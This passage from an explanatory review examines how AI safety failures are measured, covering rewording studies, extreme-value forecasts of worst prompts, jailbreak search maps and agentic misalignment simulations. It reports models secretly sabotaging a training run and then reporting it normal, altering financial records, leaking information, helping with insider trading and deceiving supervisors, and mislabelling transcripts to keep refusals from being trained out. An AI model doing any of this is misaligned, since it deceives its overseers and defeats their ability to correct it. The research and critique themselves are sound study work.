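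The comparison with direct sampling covers only prompts that failed at least once in 10,000 responses. The paper reports estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, which are too small to check by direct sampling. It is safer to read such estimates as "too rare to measure".

### Twenty-five wordings of each request

Because the estimates took less computation, the researchers could test many more prompts. They used the language model Grok-3 to write 25 rewordings of each request. Grok-3 refused to reword four requests about biological weapons, which left 309. The rewordings were not jailbreaks and kept roughly the same meaning, but the failure probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a request asking for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated failure probability rose from about one in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the worst rewording.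 Phi-4's rose from about one in a million to 19%.

The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so Angell and colleagues drew fresh responses to the worst rewordings of 100 requests. Within 100 responses, Llama-3.1-8B failed on 61% of the requests in their worst wording and 11% in the original wording. The figures were 64% and 17% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 31% and 5% for Phi-4.

A wording that fails 28% of the time produces as many failures as 2,800 wordings that fail once in 10,000, so a few wordings could easily account for most failures. Failures are spread much more widely across the underlying requests. For two of the three models, more than half of the requests had at least one wording that failed within 100 tries, so blocking the exact wordings that fail would leave most of the problem in place.

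The researchers also used the same data to test forecasting, taking a random sample of 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the highest failure probability among the other 70%. If F is the share of prompts in the sample whose failure probability is at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds the threshold is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if 2% of the sample exceeds it, 100 new prompts have an 87% chance of including at least one that does. The forecasts closely matched the results for the held-out 70%.

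This was a fairly easy test because the forecast was about new wordings of familiar requests. With 25 rewordings per request and a random split, nearly every request would have had some wordings on each side. The forecast also relied on shares that had already appeared in the evaluation set, so it can't predict a failure probability higher than any the testers have already seen.

### Twenty responses per prompt

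*The Instability of Safety* used far fewer responses per prompt but nearly three times as many prompts. It tested 876 harmful requests from two public sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to each request 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

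Between 18% and 28% of prompts, depending on the model, did not get the same label all 20 times. Some of these flips were only between refusal and partial compliance. With just two labels, the average share of prompts that flipped fell from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial compliance counted as unsafe, and to 11.4% if it counted as safe. When only the seed changed, an average of 7.8% of prompts flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. The flip rate, like the number of prompts that ever fail, can only rise as testers collect more responses, so flip rates from tests with different numbers of responses are not comparable.

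The flips at temperature 0 had two causes. The computing system produced different responses to the same prompt, with Qwen 2.5 7B giving five identical responses to only 17.6% of prompts and Llama 3.1 8B to 73.4%. The judge also labelled identical responses inconsistently, giving mixed labels to nine of the 154 prompts where all five of Qwen's responses were the same.

Twenty responses are too few to detect a prompt that fails once in 10,000, but they give a reasonable picture of prompts that fail often. The study's published figures allow a rough estimate of the top share. Of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, 454 produced full compliance at least once. For half of those 454, the expected number of tries before the first full compliance was two or fewer, so they complied about half the time or more. For 69%, the expected number was five or fewer, so they complied in at least one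 response in five.

The worst 10% of all combinations, about 350, must therefore account for at least roughly 85% of the full compliance, because the remaining 104 each complied in at most a fifth of responses. The worst 1% can account for at most about 16%. The label shares imply that around 6% of all responses fully complied, and the worst 1% would contribute only one percentage point of that even if they complied every time. So the failures come from a minority of prompts, but still from hundreds of combinations.

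Many of these prompts seem to share a topic. The paper sorted its prompts by keyword and found that 112 of them, or 13%, were about copyrighted text. These had a full compliance rate of 45.9%. The paper doesn't say which model and judge produced that figure, but on the most likely readings, copyright requests account for between 70% and nearly all of the full compliance.

The topic figures are rough. The paper's percentages for copyright, hacking and misinformation imply about 132 unstable prompts, but it reports at most 125 across all topics for any one model. If the figures are broadly right, much of this concentration comes from counting the recitation of song lyrics or book passages as harmful, and a test set without such requests would give a much lower failure rate.

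### Accelerated prompt stress testing

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) borrows an idea from reliability engineering, where manufacturers run parts under heat or vibration to make faults appear sooner. The study instead repeated each prompt many times, sometimes at a higher temperature setting. It used 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024. Four models first answered each prompt three times at temperature 0, as in an ordinary benchmark. They then answered it 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

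Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B looked almost equally safe on the three-response test, scoring 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. With 100 responses per prompt at the same temperature, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides differences between models.

That conclusion doesn't follow from these numbers. Collecting more responses to the same prompts makes an average more precise but shouldn't move it in any particular direction. Gemma's labels in the longer test correspond to a score of about 0.88 on the benchmark's own scale, and chance is very unlikely to explain why 270 responses gave 0.978 instead. Something else must have differed between the two tests, perhaps how the judge scored the responses or which version of the model was running.

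The share of prompts with no failures also fell for every model in the longer test. This happens with any model whose failures are partly random, so the drop is weak evidence of which model is safer.

In this study, the gap between Gemma and GPT-OSS depends heavily on what counts as a failure. If only harmful content counts, Gemma failed about four times as often as GPT-OSS at temperature 0 (5.4% against 1.3%). If responses that don't clearly refuse also count, the ratio rises to 11. If incoherent text counts as well, it falls to 2.5, because most of GPT-OSS's failures were incoherent. GPT-OSS's overall failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8, so a higher temperature doesn't always make failures more common.

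Broadwater found that the estimates settled after 20 to 50 responses per prompt. That may be enough to estimate an average failure rate of several per cent, but it would have been far too few to detect most of the prompts that failed in the 10,000-response test. The paper reports averages by model and by risk category, not by prompt, so it can't show whether a few prompts account for most of the failures.

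### Forecasting the worst prompt

All these tests cover only prompts that the tester already has. A developer also needs to know how bad the worst prompt will be among the millions that users send later. Jones and colleagues proposed a way to estimate this from a test of 100 to 1,000 prompts. They define worst-query risk as the highest per-prompt failure probability among *n* prompts. They also define behaviour frequency, the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a threshold, and aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when the model responds once to each of *n* prompts.

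Their method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Its central theorem is that, for a wide range of starting distributions, the distribution of the largest of many independent draws approaches one of three standard shapes. One of these is the Gumbel distribution. Far enough into its tail, the logarithm of the share of cases above a given value falls in a straight line as the value rises.

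Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the researchers first convert each failure probability *p* into a score with no upper limit:

ψ = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, a probability of one in a million gives a score of −2.63, 1% gives −1.53, 50% gives 0.37 and 99% gives 4.60. The survival function S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. If the tail has the Gumbel shape, then for high scores

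log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. The researchers estimate a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of *n* prompts, they find the score Q that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Setting S(Q) = 1/n gives −log n = aQ + b, and therefore

Q = −(log n + b)/a

The paper prints this last formula with a minus sign before b, which appears to be a mistake, since it contradicts the preceding line and the derivation in the paper's appendix.

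An example with invented numbers shows how the forecast works. A tester measures 1,000 prompts. The worst has a failure probability of 1%, the tenth worst has 0.1%, and the eight between them lie on a straight line joining the two. The worst prompt has a score of −1.53 and corresponds to a share of 1/1,000, while the tenth worst has a score of −1.93 and corresponds to a share of 10/1,000. These values give a = −5.68 and b = −15.58.

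For 100,000 prompts, log n is 11.51, so Q is −0.72 and the forecast failure probability is 13%. For a million prompts it is 26%. The formula also returns the observed 1% for 1,000 prompts, whereas the printed version, which differs by a sign, gives 98%.

Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, −log p is multiplied by the same factor, here two-thirds. It falls from 6.9 for one prompt in 100 to 4.6 for one in 1,000, 3.1 for one in 10,000 and 2.0 for one in 100,000. A forecast this far beyond the data depends heavily on the measured failure rates. If the worst prompt had failed 0.5% or 2% of the time instead of 1%, a line through the same two ranks would forecast 4% or 29% for 100,000 prompts instead of 13%. Fitting the line to ten points reduces this sensitivity, but ten is still a small number.

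If the line in the invented example held for all prompts and not only the highest-scoring ones, which the method does not assume, the failure rate would be about 0.007%. Failures would be concentrated, with the worst 1% of prompts accounting for about 73% of them and the worst 10% for about 96%. Yet, much as with model D, a prompt that had failed once would fail again only about 2% of the time.

### How accurate the forecasts were

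The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts about each one. Sampling many responses to every prompt would have taken too much compute, so in most tests Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it. They compared their method with a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

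| Quantity forecast | Prompts tested | Prompts forecast | Error, top-ten line | Error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a fixed harmful sentence | 100–1,000 | 10,000–90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold for a keyword | 100–1,000 | All prompts | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Aggregate risk for the fixed sentence | 1,000 | 10,000–500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of useful instructions | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 | 0.17 | Too little data |
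| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 100–1,000 | 10,000–90,000 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

In the first row, about 72% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the true risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal forecast. A developer would probably prefer overestimates to underestimates, though regular overestimates could also lead to wasted effort.

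The fourth row is the closest to a real safety test. For this row, the researchers drew 100 to 500 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a keyword for the substance. The forecast's error of 0.17 corresponds to a factor of about 1.5. Reusing the highest probability in the test gave an error of 0.47. When no test prompt had a failure probability above one half but a later prompt did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. But the forecasts extended to at most 10,000 prompts, and a response can mention a keyword without giving useful instructions.

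In the last row, the prompts were system prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a failure meant choosing the misaligned answer to a two-option question, for example resisting a shutdown. The error is small partly because many of these probabilities were already high, and a forecast can't be wrong by orders of magnitude when the true value is near 1. Forecasts would be most useful when no system prompt in the test has a failure probability above one half, and in those cases the error rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal method.

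All the Claude models in this study date from 2024 and are several generations old. The forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many prompts as the test had used. A popular chatbot receives billions of prompts, and it is unknown whether the line stays straight that far out.

### What the forecasts assume

The method assumes that the highest scores in the test already lie in the tail of the distribution. With 100 prompts, the ten highest scores are the top 10%, which is not very extreme. This may be why the error for the fixed harmful sentence fell by about 0.7 orders of magnitude as the test grew from 100 to 1,000 prompts.

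A larger test doesn't help if the worst failures belong to a kind of prompt that the test never sampled. Suppose a model always fails on one prompt in 20,000, perhaps because the prompt contains a rare phrase, and otherwise behaves well. A test of 1,000 prompts will miss every such prompt 95% of the time, and its ten highest scores will then show no sign of them. A deployment with 100,000 prompts will contain about five. Extreme value forecasting works when failure probabilities rise smoothly from ordinary prompts to the worst ones, so it can't detect failures like model A's, where a few prompts always fail and similar prompts never do.

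The forecasts also depend on the assumption that later prompts resemble the test prompts. Jones and colleagues drew both from the same generator, so their experiments couldn't test this.

Finally, the calculation treats prompts as independent. That held in the experiments, but real users copy prompts from one another and send small variations of the same request. If the ten highest scores in a test all come from variations on one request, the fitted line describes that request rather than the whole tail. In deployment, 100,000 messages that include many copies contain fewer distinct prompts, so a very bad one is less likely to appear. But once someone has found such a prompt, copying makes it much more common than the forecast assumes.

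### Rare prompts instead of rare responses

Repeated sampling is used to find rare responses to a known prompt. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies rare prompts instead. According to Jones and colleagues, it estimates how often prompts drawn from a synthetic distribution lead a model to produce one specific token under greedy decoding, which removes the randomness from the responses. Each prompt then either always produces the token or never does, so the result measures how frequent the behaviour is across prompts and doesn't capture prompts that fail only some of the time.

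*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) extends this approach to whole responses and to closed models. The researchers generate prompts by drawing random numbers and converting them into tokens using a second, open model. They score the response to each prompt and keep the prompts with the most extreme scores. They then make small random changes to those prompts and keep only the changed prompts whose scores are at least as extreme as the cut-off. They raise the cut-off and repeat. The estimated probability of the extreme behaviour is the product of the shares kept at each round. If a tester keeps the top 10% twice and 30% of the final set reaches the target, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%.

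Eshra and colleagues report that as few as 200 responses were enough to estimate the probability of severe cases. They applied the method to ten open models and to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are much newer than the models in the other studies here. The behaviours they studied were extremely long answers and endless repetition, which are wasteful rather than harmful. Every model showed some of this behaviour, but the probabilities varied greatly with the model and how the prompts were generated.

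The paper warns against reading these probabilities as rates in actual use, since no real user sends prompts drawn from this distribution. Replaying past user conversations gives more realistic prompts, but Eshra and colleagues point out that the resulting estimates become imprecise when failures are very rare.

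## Rewording prompts and changing scenarios

Suppose model A's 1,000 prompts are 100 requests, each worded ten ways. Its ten failing prompts could be all ten wordings of one request, or one wording from each of ten requests. The between-prompt variance is 0.0099 in both cases. In the first case, all of that variance is between requests. In the second, only 0.0009 is between requests, and the remaining 0.009 is between wordings of the same request.

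The remedy also depends on how many requests the failures come from. If they all come from one request, the developer can train the model to refuse it. If they come from ten, the model already refuses each request in nine wordings out of ten, and the developer has to work out what the failing wordings have in common, if anything.

To find out whether a failure is isolated or widespread, researchers keep the meaning of the request the same and have a rewriter, usually another language model, change its wording, length, format or surrounding details. They then sample several responses to each version. Angell and colleagues did this with 25 rewordings of each request. Even 20 rewordings give a rough answer. If none of them reliably causes the failure, the original looks isolated, because probably fewer than 14% of the wordings that the rewriter tends to produce would reliably cause it.

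The original prompt also needs fresh responses, because the tester chose it for having failed. It may be the worst of a group of similar prompts, most of which fail fairly often, in which case it will look more isolated than it is.

### Published test prompts

One group of researchers applied this design to an insider-trading scenario from Scheurer and colleagues. In the original work, GPT-4 traded on inside information under pressure and deceived its supervisors about it. For the new study, the researchers generated 200 rewordings with the same meaning, 50 in each of four length classes from much shorter to much longer. They ran each version 100 times on each model and counted how often the model helped with the trade instead of refusing.

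| Model | How often it helped with the trade |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never, in any wording |
| Llama 2 | More often as prompts approached the published length, and still often beyond it |
| Claude Haiku 3, Mistral, Mistral 3, Qwen 2 | Most often near the published prompt, less often when prompts were much shorter or longer |
| Qwen 3 | 0% for much shorter prompts, about 30% for slightly shorter ones |
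| Llama 3.3 | Over 85% for the published prompt, 1% for shorter ones |

Claude Sonnet 4's result covers about 20,000 responses, so its refusal in this scenario doesn't depend on a lucky wording. Llama 2 fails on a wide range of prompts, and the published one is no worse than others of similar length. Llama 3.3 fails mainly near the published wording, so a test that used only that wording would misrepresent how the model handles insider trading.

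The researchers suspect that the scenario entered the training data of newer models and created a blind spot, but they acknowledge that the cause is an open question. Training on a published test would more naturally teach a model to pass it, and the original dataset carried a marker meant to keep it out of training. Milder peaks also appeared in older models, whose training data was less likely to include the text.

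There are at least two other explanations. Researchers who publish a scenario usually choose one that produces the misconduct, so its wording may be unusually effective on many models, whether or not those models trained on it. And a much shorter version may leave out details that put the model under pressure, even if it keeps the basic meaning. Running the same experiment on an effective but unpublished scenario would help separate these explanations. Because the study used only one scenario, it also can't compare variation within a family of prompts with variation between families.

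### Fourteen models and three evaluations

Another group varied the prompts in three tests of misalignment: MASK, which measures honesty; APE, which measures whether a model attempts to persuade; and a custom test of sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. They used GPT-4o-mini to write 26 variations of each base prompt, from typos and formatting changes to shifts in tone and framing. They tested 14 models of widely varying capability, collecting 20 responses to each original prompt and four to each variation. They expected larger models to be less sensitive to the variations, and changes of tone to matter more than typos.

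The results were noisy and supported neither expectation. Models scored fairly consistently when the group repeated a prompt, but a model that looked very misaligned on one evaluation could look fine on another. The clearest exception was hypothetical framing, which consistently made models more sycophantic. The effect was smaller in more capable models, although that trend seems to be due to a few weak Llama models.

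With only four responses per variation, the measured rate for a model that fails half the time would differ from the original prompt's rate by about 20 percentage points on average, even if the rewording had no effect. The group found changes larger than the ordinary variation between repeats mainly in the sycophancy test, which used a continuous score instead of a yes-or-no label. A continuous score can register smaller changes, so the other two tests may have missed them.

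The group acknowledged the limits of its five-day project, which spent about $80 on the final run. It used two base prompts each for MASK and APE and three for sycophancy, and many scores were near 0 or 1, which left little room for change. Seven base prompts are too few to estimate how much scores vary between requests. The study gives some reason to think that the choice of evaluation matters more than the wording within it, because models' scores differed so much between the three evaluations.

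Other studies isolate single features of a prompt. In *Mood Matters* (2026), commands and plain statements drew the most refusals, both for harmful requests (100% and 98%) and for harmless ones (25% and 30%). In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), replacing the word that most provoked refusal made small open models refuse harmful prompts less often, but the measured harmfulness of their responses rose by at most 0.04. A response that isn't a refusal can still be useless to someone with bad intentions, so a study that counts only refusals will overstate how much wording changes the failure rate.

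### Maps of failure regions

Rewording a known prompt tests other prompts close to it. Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, tried to cover a much wider range. They used a language model to place prompts on a 25-by-25 grid. One axis measures how indirectly the prompt is worded, from a plain request to a metaphor or hypothetical, and the other measures how much authority the user claims.

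The search began with 100 prompts covering ten categories of harm. At each of 15,000 steps, the program picked a prompt from the grid, altered it and sent the new version to the model being tested. Two AI judges then scored the response from 0 to 1 for each category, and the highest category score became the prompt's score. The new prompt replaced the one already in its cell if it scored higher. The paper defines an attraction basin as a connected region of cells scoring above 0.5.

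| Model | Cells filled, of 625 | Filled cells scoring above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 (93.9%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 (64.3%) |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 |

Munshi and colleagues attribute Llama's near-universal failures to shallow safety training that prompts can bypass almost anywhere on the grid. In GPT-OSS, safe and unsafe cells lie next to each other, which they interpret as a sign of separate weaknesses that a developer could patch. They also acknowledge that using only two axes loses information and that the search may have explored some models too little; nearly two-thirds of GPT-OSS's grid stayed empty.

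Each cell keeps only the worst prompt found there, so a nearly all-red map does not show that nearly all prompts fail. Llama's search made about 38 attempts for every cell it filled. If every attempt had the same independent 7% chance of scoring above 0.5, about 94% of the cells would still end up unsafe. For GPT-OSS, with about 66 attempts per filled cell, a chance of about 1.5% would produce its 64%. The true chances were probably higher and varied between attempts.

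The share of unsafe cells also depends on the search method. A different attack algorithm filled 395 cells on GPT-OSS, of which only 18.5% scored above 0.5. The same problem affects the paper's claim that the basins survive defences. With a filter that rewrote prompts before they reached Llama, 91.5% of the filled cells were still unsafe, but the search filled far fewer cells, so the number of unsafe ones fell from 370 to about 107.

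GPT-5-Mini's highest score was exactly 0.50 with every search method. The scoring gives equal weight to the judges' votes and their stated probabilities, so 0.50 may be the most a response can score when neither judge votes "unsafe". If so, the model's average of 0.47 would not mean that its answers were moderately harmful.

Neighbouring cells on this map may also contain requests about different crimes, because the axes describe only how a request is made. A basin is therefore not quite a region of similar prompts. To show that a failure extends to nearby prompts, a tester would still have to reword the prompt in one cell and sample the model's responses again.

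The researchers ran shorter searches on five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large 3, and found 28 cells in which all five failed. If the models' unsafe cells were unrelated, we would expect less than one. But the searches share a set of starting prompts and a way of altering them, so they would tend to explore the same cells first, which may partly explain the overlap.

### Searching for clusters of failures

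Developers who already have thousands of test results can search them for patterns instead of generating new prompts. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a study of image classifiers, describes slice discovery algorithms as methods that divide a dataset into coherent groups, or slices, with high error rates. Nobody has to guess in advance where the model is weak. Among prompts, a slice might be "long prompts" or "questions about medicines".

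*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a geography error. GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London and that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. Both errors suggest that the model treats colder places as more northern. In the paper's proposed method, an algorithm picks out errors that may belong together and a person confirms or rejects each one.

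They tested it on online comments that people had already labelled, using Llama-3.1-8B to represent the text numerically. For one slice, comments marked as disagreement, 250 confirmations out of a possible 12,504 were enough to identify members with about 86% accuracy. Slices about identity, such as comments mentioning Christians, were easier than slices about readers' reactions, probably because they share vocabulary. The test shows that a person can teach an algorithm to recognise an existing category with few confirmations, but finding a slice that nobody had thought of is harder.

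The algorithm may also find only part of a category. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that a model that does badly on a discovered slice often does no worse than usual on all the examples the slice appears to represent. If an algorithm returns 12 failed prompts about medicines, the developer should test the model on many more prompts about medicines before concluding that the topic is the problem.

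Chance is a further danger. Someone who checks 41 unrelated properties, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by accident, has an 88% chance of finding at least one false pattern. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, designed a procedure to catch such accidents:

1. Fix a list of yes-or-no properties before looking at the errors, and split the examples into two sets.
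2. In one set, compare the error rates of examples with and without each property.
3. Shuffle the yes-or-no labels among the examples and repeat the comparison many times, to see how large a difference chance can produce.
4. Keep the properties whose differences stand out from the shuffled ones.
5. Check those on the other set, and report a pattern only if it points the same way and the difference is at least ten percentage points.

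They first tried the procedure on Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to 160 table-reading questions, some of them deliberately made harder by requiring more lookups. The error rate was 65% on the harder questions and 7.5% on the rest. The procedure confirmed six patterns, but five involved the same long chains of lookups, so counting confirmed patterns can exaggerate the number of separate causes. It confirmed none in samples from two public benchmarks, although a standard slice-finding algorithm reported groups with high error rates in both.

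To measure false alarms, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that any pattern was accidental. With the 41 properties from one benchmark, the first stage still found a pattern 23% of the time. Checking those patterns on the second set reduced this to 8.5%. With a long-established statistical correction for multiple tests, the two rates were lower, at 4.6% and 1.4%.

Because the procedure is this cautious, it misses most real patterns in small samples. When one group's true error rate was ten percentage points higher, the procedure confirmed the difference less than 4% of the time. The difference had to be at least 36 points for the procedure to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The null results on the public benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that errors there are spread evenly.

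Concentration is even harder to detect when safety failures are rare. Suppose 1,000 prompts produce ten failures, and five of them fall on the 100 prompts that mention medicines. A tenth of the prompts then accounts for half the failures. But the failure rates are 5% on those prompts and about 0.6% on the rest, so the difference is too small to meet a ten-point threshold. For failures this rare, a ratio of rates is more useful than a difference.

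The confirming data should also consist of new prompts. If a model like A happens to fail on ten prompts that are mostly long, it will fail on the same ten when the tester reruns them, and the same accidental link with length will appear again.

### Differences between kinds of harm

Testers define harm categories in advance, which reduces the risk of finding patterns by accident. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 121 models through 46 tests divided into 215 categories. For each model on each test, they calculated the standard deviation of the category scores and the gap between the best and worst categories, then averaged the results.

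| Area tested | Average standard deviation (points out of 100) | Average gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to jailbreaks | 17.8 | 47.0 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 12.4 | 41.1 |
| General safety training | 5.6 | 16.8 |
| Unusual writing styles | 4.4 | 13.6 |

The paper infers that resisting one style of jailbreak offers almost no guarantee of resisting another. The gap between a model's results on different styles can't establish this, because it would also be large if the same styles were hard for every model to resist. In that case, a model that resists one style better than other models do might also resist the other styles better. To test the claim, we would need to separate the effect of attack style that all models share from the effects specific to particular combinations of model and style.

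Models also pass most of the general safety tests, so those scores can vary less than jailbreak scores. Some of the variation is noise, because Deniz and colleagues ran each prompt once, at temperature 0. If a category had 50 prompts and a pass rate of 95%, chance differences in which prompts were included would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points, more than half of the 5.6 in the table.

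Grok 3's safety scores were moderately uneven on one test with five categories. It scored above 90 in two and below 70 in the other three. If the categories were equally large, the three weak ones would account for at least 82% of the failures, but they would also contain 60% of the prompts. Blocking one topic wouldn't solve a problem spread across three categories. These failures are much less concentrated than those in *The Instability of Safety*, which appear to cluster in copyright requests.

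### Scenarios built to elicit misconduct

Tests of AI agents vary the whole scenario. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, published by Anthropic, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) wrote simulated workplaces in which a model could misbehave and tried them on models from six developers. Another AI played the human characters and supplied the results of the model's actions. When a scenario produced striking misconduct, the team ran it 20 times on each of 12 or 13 models and had GPT-5.5 classify the outcomes.

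One scenario puts the model in charge of an AI training run that it has objected to on ethical grounds. In the featured example, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file with zeros so that the training had no effect, then reported that the run was normal. In another scenario, a company founder asks the model to alter financial records to hide a payment to himself. A third gives the model evidence that its own developer is publishing a misleading safety result. The table shows how many of 20 runs involved each kind of misconduct for seven of the models.

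| Model | Secret sabotage | Altering records | Leaking information outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All models tested | 12 of 240 | 119 of 260 | 9 of 260 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 11 of the 12 cases of secret sabotage, while 11 of 13 models altered records at least once. DeepSeek V4 altered records every time but never secretly sabotaged the training run. Averaging over the three scenarios would hide most of these differences, because much of the variation comes from particular combinations of model and scenario. However, zero cases in 20 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.

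The model's input can also differ across the 20 runs, because the AI playing the human characters can take each conversation in a different direction. The results therefore combine this variation with the model's own randomness. That makes DeepSeek's 20 failures out of 20 stronger evidence that it fails across a wide range of inputs, but the runs can't show how likely it is to fail on any one prompt.

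In a fourth set of tests, the team isolated the effect of a single sentence more cleanly. Models had to label 18 transcripts as "compliant" or "non-compliant". Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction in every transcript, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt said that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 calls. When the prompt said that the "compliant" transcripts would be used for this instead, the figure was 3.3%. The failures cluster around this one detail but recur across many transcripts. Other developers' models had much lower failure rates, but these may not hold on other topics, because the team had chosen transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to care about, such as mass surveillance.

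Scenarios like these can show that a behaviour exists. In 11 of 20 simulated runs, a current model secretly undermined its developer's training run and reported success. It was reasonable to doubt beforehand that a model would do this, but 11 cases are hard to call a fluke of one conversation, at least within the simulation.

These tests can't show how common the behaviour is, because they measure what a model does in such situations, not how often the situations arise. If one work session in a million resembled the sabotage scenario, Gemini's 55% rate would add about one case per two million sessions. Nobody knows the real proportion, and other situations would add cases too.

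Comparing models is risky for a related reason. Lynch and colleagues refined the sabotage scenario mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and warn that a low rate for another model may only mean that they didn't find the version that would affect it. Small revisions changed the results. Opus 4.5 sometimes leaked information in earlier versions where a human colleague played a more active part, but never in the final 20 runs.

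The models may also have recognised that they were in a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned the possibility in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs. It sabotaged secretly in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, but there are too few runs to tell whether the suspicion made any difference. A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it.

### Whether a fix carries over to new scenarios

Training experiments can also show how far a failure extends. If teaching a model to behave well in some scenarios also improves its behaviour in very different ones, the failures probably had a common source. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe such experiments at Anthropic, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their main tests gave the model a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

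Researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations much like the tests. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%. But training on situations so close to the tests didn't reduce misconduct in a separate, broader audit. A developer who looked only at the original tests would have concluded the problem was nearly gone.

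Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on a quite different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice, so the AI itself is never tempted. About 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the improvement that had taken 85 million tokens of near-copies, and the resulting model did best in the broader audit. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

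Their explanation is that earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, so in unfamiliar agent scenarios the model relied on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, including from science fiction. This fits an experiment in which Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in a sabotage scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. If the explanation is right, the blackmail and sabotage failures are examples of what can happen across a wide range of situations that the safety training never covered.

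Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the original misconduct tests. Yet in the summer 2026 simulations, Claude Opus 4.6 altered financial records in 8 of 20 runs and gave the wrong label in 62.2% of calls when the correct one would have helped to train away refusals. There was no version of Opus 4.6 without the new training to compare it with, so the training may have helped in those scenarios, but it didn't remove the problem.

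## Comparing fine-tunes, training seeds and checkpoints

Researchers who train their own models can make the comparison that was missing for Opus 4.6 by producing many versions of a model that differ in only one factor, such as the training data, seed or number of training steps, and giving them all the same prompts. If one version accounts for most of the failures, the researchers can look into what was different about its training.

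Each version needs to be tested several times, because its score varies slightly between tests and a small gap between two versions may be luck. Further training on almost any data can weaken a model's refusals, so a version trained on suspect data also needs to be compared with one trained the same way on harmless data. Nearly all the evidence comes from fine-tunes because pretraining runs are so expensive to repeat.

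### Repeating a fine-tune with different seeds

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two ordinary question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. Neither dataset contained safety-related questions. They ran each combination of model and dataset with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs (complete passes through the data), which gave 100 checkpoints. Another 50 came from a variant in which Llama trained on its own answers. They then gave every checkpoint the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a public safety test, and counted how many it fulfilled.

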